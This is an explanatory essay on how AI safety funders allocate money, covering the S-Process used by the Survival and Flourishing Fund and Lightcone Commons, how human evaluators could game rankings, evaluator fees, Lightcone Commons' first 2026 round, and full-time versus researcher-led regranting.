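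### How evaluators share one pot of money

The SFF and Lightcone Commons both use a method called the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Its main idea is that a project's first dollar usually does more good than its last. A team may need $60,000 to start work, while another $60,000 would only make the work slightly faster. An evaluator therefore estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding, instead of giving the project a single score. They stop when another project could use that dollar better.

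Donors do the same for evaluators. They might follow one evaluator for the first $100,000, then switch to another once the first has only weaker projects left to fund. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, software then allocates money for each evaluator in turn, always to the project that evaluator values most at that point. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to rank projects by priority. If several evaluators want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

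Suppose two donors have $200,000 each. One trusts Anna, the interpretability researcher from the earlier examples, and Carla equally, so each of them directs $100,000. The other donor gives David the full $200,000. All three evaluators want to fund the same projects in the same order:

1. a tool for monitoring AI systems, up to $80,000
2. an interpretability team, up to $60,000
3. a theory project, up to $150,000
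4. a training course, with whatever remains.

Anna and Carla each pay a quarter of the bill for every project, and David pays half. The course gets the last $110,000.

Suppose Anna overrates the interpretability team and wants to give it $300,000. She pays her $20,000 for the monitoring tool and her $15,000 share of the team's first $60,000. The others stop funding the team there, so she gives it her remaining $65,000 alone, bringing its total to $125,000. Carla and David cover her missing share of the theory project, and the course gets $65,000 less.

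| Project | Nobody overrates interpretability | Only Anna does | Anna also leaves out the monitoring tool | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Interpretability team | $60,000 | $125,000 | $145,000 | $300,000 |
| Theory project | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Training course | $110,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

Anna can never misdirect more than the $100,000 that a donor has entrusted to her. Projects that the others rank highly keep their funding, and the damage falls on the projects they would have funded last. The donor can also see where the money would go before committing any. If the donor moves Anna's $100,000 to Carla, the amounts return to those in the first column.

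The third column shows how an evaluator could game the method. Anna knows that Carla and David will fund the monitoring tool anyway, so she leaves it off her list and saves $20,000 for her favourite. Zvi Mowshowitz admits that people can exploit the S-Process to some extent, but thinks they can't do so without being obvious. On Lightcone Commons, every donor and evaluator can see Anna's ranking by default, and they would wonder why she had left out a project that everyone else put first. Her gaming would be harder to spot if she ranked the tool only slightly too low.

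The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also tried averaging. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a simulated evaluator that gave equal weight to everyone's estimates. If Anna values the next dollar for the interpretability team at 9 and the other two each value it at 3, the simulated value is 5. A donor who followed the simulated evaluator would be less exposed to Anna's bias, but also less likely to fund an unusual project that only she understood.

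Neither method helps when all the evaluators make the same mistake. In the last column, interpretability gets three quarters of the money and the theory project gets almost nothing, even though every evaluator has followed the rules and donors see no disagreement. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons could share mistakes partly because Oliver Habryka chooses every evaluator whom a donor doesn't bring in, and his staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. A donor who worries about this can bring in an evaluator from outside Habryka's circle, if they know one.

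### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, keeps the SFF's basic method but drops much of the compulsory work that had overloaded SFF evaluators. Its evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings, and they can recommend projects that never applied. A researcher could rank ten interpretability projects and no others.

This makes better use of specialists, but a proposal on Lightcone Commons may never get an expert's attention if none of the evaluators follows its subject. Staff there read everything, whereas the SFF required at least one evaluator to investigate each application. Donors may also send less money to evaluators who rank only a few projects, because those evaluators are less useful to them.

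The SFF normally considers an application only if it has already received a "speculation grant", a small early payment from someone with a budget for the purpose, although evaluators can make exceptions. Lightcone Commons has no such requirement, but it lets donors give trusted people budgets for immediate grants, and it repays those budgets if the project does well in the next round. Suppose a researcher gives $10,000 to a student in September. If evaluators later award the project $25,000, $10,000 goes back into the researcher's budget and the student gets the other $15,000. If they award only $6,000, all of it goes back into the budget, which leaves the researcher with $4,000 less for future grants.

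A researcher who chooses well could therefore use the same $50,000 four times a year. The rule also makes overspending visible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that in 2025 some of its speculation grants were larger than the amounts evaluators later recommended for the same organisations, by about $590,000 in total.

However, the rule rewards researchers for predicting what evaluators will like. A researcher who funds a strange project that only they understand may never get the money back, yet backing such projects is one of the best reasons to give a researcher a budget. Habryka encourages donors to refund part of a grant that nearly succeeded, and to enlarge the budgets of people whose grants turn out well. For unusual research, donors should probably wait for results before deciding whether to refund a grant or enlarge a budget.

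No donor or evaluator can veto someone else's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share a platform, and a veto would let one rival block a good project. But without one, a project that could do real harm needs only one willing donor to get funded. Habryka can refuse to process a payment through his own organisations, though the donor could still send the money directly.

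### What a 2% fee rewards

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them. If seven evaluators shared a round of $15 million to $25 million equally, each would direct $2.1 million to $3.6 million and earn $43,000 to $71,000. An evaluator who worked the 60 to 80 hours that Lightcone Commons treats as a minimum in a first round would earn roughly $500 to $1,200 an hour. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes this pay as a little below industry salaries but better than almost anything else in the nonprofit world.

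Paying evaluators makes sense, because few people will do 80 hours of difficult work for strangers as a favour. But the fee depends on how much money an evaluator moves, so an evaluator earns $2,000 on a $100,000 grant whether the grant is brilliant or wasted. Donors are supposed to correct this by following only good evaluators. That works if donors can recognise good judgement, but many use evaluators because they can't judge the research themselves. They may reward confident writing or opinions they already hold.

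The fee also means that evaluators lose income if they stop directing donors' money. Marius Hobbhahn had trouble finding enough good projects on scheming for his Manifund budget. If he had been an evaluator on Lightcone Commons, he would have lost $1,000 by telling a donor to spend $50,000 elsewhere. Once donors have assigned an evaluator $1 million, the fee is $20,000 whether the evaluator divides the money among five well-known organisations or 50 unknown researchers. The 50 small grants take far more work, but they are also where a working researcher's contacts are most valuable.

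Lightspeed Grants, which ran on the same software, instead paid each of its five evaluators a flat $20,000. A flat payment gives evaluators no reason to chase donors' money or hide that they have run out of good projects, but it also gives them no reason to work beyond the minimum. An hourly rate with a generous cap would probably suit researchers best, since a specialist who examined only ten proposals would still be paid for that time.

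Habryka suggests that when donors bring in their own employees as evaluators, the fee should go to the employer or be waived. This arrangement avoids some of the problems above.

### The first round

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled the grants for its first round. Most of the money Habryka listed at the launch came from large donors. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors together offered at least $5 million. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to add about $2 million each.

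Habryka had confirmed seven evaluators by then: himself, Mowshowitz, Parikh, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, had agreed to join later rounds. None of the seven led a team that runs alignment experiments, as Nanda and Ethan Perez do, so even excellent grants from this group would be weak evidence for using active researchers as grantmakers.

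Some evaluators had more than one role. Parikh headed both contributing funds, and Habryka ran the platform and had helped manage the LTFF. Lightcone Commons waived its 3% fee and the evaluators' 2% fee on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. One reader of the LTFF's announcement welcomed this but thought the fees were the smaller issue, because in such a small field much of the money would go to the evaluators' friends and former colleagues. The reader considered this unavoidable and acceptable as long as people recognised it.

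### Hiring for time instead of expertise

The S-Process saves evaluators from arguing over every dollar, but it still depends on full-time staff. The Lightspeed round took about eight months of staff time at Lightcone, on top of the evaluators' work. A funder could also hire people to do most of the evaluation, as Rebecca Kagan suggested when she proposed fund managers with more time and less expertise.

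Her idea could save a lot of research time. Suppose a full-time team had read all 878 applications the LTFF received in the year to March 2023 and sent researchers only the tenth that depended on difficult technical questions. At an hour per application, researchers would have spent about 88 hours, compared with the roughly 3,000 hours that the fund's staff and managers had between them.

The team could reject good projects without knowing it, which is why Asya Bergal ended up rereading whole applications at the LTFF. A researcher could instead check a random sample of the rejections. If one in ten rejections were wrong, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake. When the sample turned up several mistakes, the researcher could explain them to the team, which would then need less checking. The funder would still need someone to recruit and manage the team,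 which would be hard for a part-time chair with a job elsewhere.

EA Funds chose to hire a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, for its new Transformative AI Fund. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. EA Funds attributes the recent success of its animal welfare fund mainly to a full-time head who hired a strong team, and hopes to repeat that success. EA Funds still values expertise. It wants an associate program officer who knows the field well enough to have their own views about it, and Parikh advises the fund.

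The closure of the LTFF allows a rough comparison of part-time and full-time grantmaking. About $2.8 million of its remaining money was for projects chosen by its part-time managers, mostly through Lightcone Commons, while about $0.9 million went to Lundin's team. The same donors' money is paying for both arrangements at almost the same time, though the two sets of grants will differ in other ways. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports with impact assessments, the first by the end of 2026. If someone assessed the LTFF managers' last grants in the same way, donors would have better evidence than they have now.

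### Researchers who fund part of their own budgets

Manifund's staff will still do the administration if researchers at AI companies fund part of their own regranting budgets, as Manifund now wants. This matters because many rich donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which can usually pay only established charities. To support an independent researcher, these donors have to find a charity willing to pass on the money, as Manifund does for its regrantors.

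Manifund also handles loans and investments. Jueyan Zhang of the funder AISTOF used it to lend $400,000 to the research group Ink & Switch and to invest $350,000 in the company Seldon. Manifund's general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account on its site, so a successful investment gives the regrantor a larger grant budget rather than a personal profit.

Researchers who already spend time looking for projects to fund with their own money lose less research time when they also direct a donor's. For example, if a donor adds $50,000 to a researcher's own $50,000 and this takes 20 extra hours, a researcher whose time is worth $1,000 an hour has to make the donor's money do 40% more good to justify the work. If the researcher had spent 60 hours on the donor's $50,000 alone, that money would have had to do 120% more good.

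Researchers may also choose more carefully when their own money is at stake. But if they can decide which grants their own money funds, they could spend it on the projects they believe in and use the donor's money for favours to friends. Manifund could prevent this by taking half of every grant from the researcher's money and half from the donor's. A researcher who wanted to give a former student $20,000 would then have to pay $10,000 of it personally.

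Relying on the employees' wealth is risky because much of it depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would reduce a promised $100,000 in shares to $20,000. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI, so other donors might not be able to make up the difference. Anthropic has since gone public, which makes its shares easier to sell. Employees who sell before they promise the money protect their grantees from a crash and have less to lose if a grantee publishes a damaging report about their employer.
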